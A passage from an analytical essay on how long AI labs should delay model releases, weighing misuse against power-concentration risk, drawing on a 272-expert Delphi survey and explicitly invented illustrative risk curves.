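The insider might also have a newer model that the laboratory hasn't told anyone about, in which case releasing the older one would help the defenders less than this calculation suggests. Both papers cover the release of a single model and leave out what the laboratory builds next, even though the danger of concentrated power depends heavily on it.

Including power concentration would tend to shorten the best delay, but both models also leave out a harm of open release that would lengthen it. As Barnett and Scher argue, the spread of systems that can help with AI research adds frontier developers and makes a coordinated pause harder. Together, these omissions could make the models either too favourable to delay or not favourable enough, and the net effect probably differs between an AI system that is good at hacking and one that is good at AI research.

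The models also omit how a window affects relations between countries. Mosk finds that Glasswing made software security more unequal, because firms in only some countries had access to Mythos. A planner who cared only about total harm might accept this inequality, but a government whose companies had to wait would probably see it as an American advantage.

### What 272 experts expect

Without measurements of either risk, one option is to ask experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 of them in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 kinds of AI risk was to cause a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses,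 or comparable harm such as global democratic collapse.

The experts also considered a scenario in which governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe if practices don't change | 95% confidence interval | With practical mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
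| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |

The experts regard power centralisation as nearly as dangerous as the capabilities that worry supporters of nonproliferation, and the confidence intervals overlap too much to tell which they consider more dangerous. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, the order reversed, with 23.5% including power centralisation and 21.6% including dangerous capabilities.

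These numbers are evidence against dismissing either danger as a fringe concern, but they may be too high. Experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried, and they rated only the risks they said they knew about. About 120 claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities and 80 in power centralisation. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and note that specialists often give much higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records.

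### Why the ratings can't be used as curves

The categories don't match the risks very well if a model uses 21.5% as the misuse risk and 18% as the concentration risk. "Dangerous capabilities" includes AI systems that cause mass harm on their own, and it overlaps with "weapons and cyberattacks", so adding the two would count some disasters twice. "Power centralisation" includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as control that nobody can check.

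The outcomes also differ greatly in severity. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and a permanent world dictatorship would both count as catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong in the same category as more than 100 million deaths, rather than one million. If a developer could reduce the chance of a dictatorship by one percentage point by accepting a two-point increase in the chance of a $100 billion cyberattack, the total probability of catastrophe would rise, but most people would probably think the trade was worthwhile.

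Another problem with the mitigated figures is that Saeri and colleagues didn't specify which mitigations the experts should imagine. An expert on dangerous capabilities might have imagined strict limits on open weights, while an expert on power centralisation imagined laws that forced companies to share their models. If so, no single policy could achieve both the 12% and the 11%.

The most serious problem is that the survey never asked how either risk depends on the speed of diffusion. Each rating is at best one point on a curve, and many curves pass through the same point. Suppose the experts had in mind a lag of four months, roughly the average for open-weight models in early 2026. The table shows three pairs of invented curves of the same form as those at the start of this section. In every pair, concentration risk is 18% and misuse risk is 21.5% at four months.

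| Concentration risk | Misuse risk | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rises towards 37%, with a time constant of 6 months | Falls from 58%, with a time constant of 4 months | About 10 months |
| Rises towards 37%, with a time constant of 6 months | Falls from 25%, with a time constant of 24 months | None |
| Rises towards 21%, with a time constant of 2 months | Falls from 25%, with a time constant of 24 months | Endless |

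All three pairs fit the survey equally well but imply completely different policies. Surveying more experts or narrowing the confidence intervals wouldn't help choose between them, because the pairs differ on delays that the survey didn't cover.

A better survey would ask the same experts to estimate both risks for several delays, such as none, six months and two years, and would specify who was waiting. It would also need separate questions for different technologies, because the same AI system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024, *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*). The experts would also have to estimate how fast AI would improve, because that determines the size of the capability gap each delay would create.
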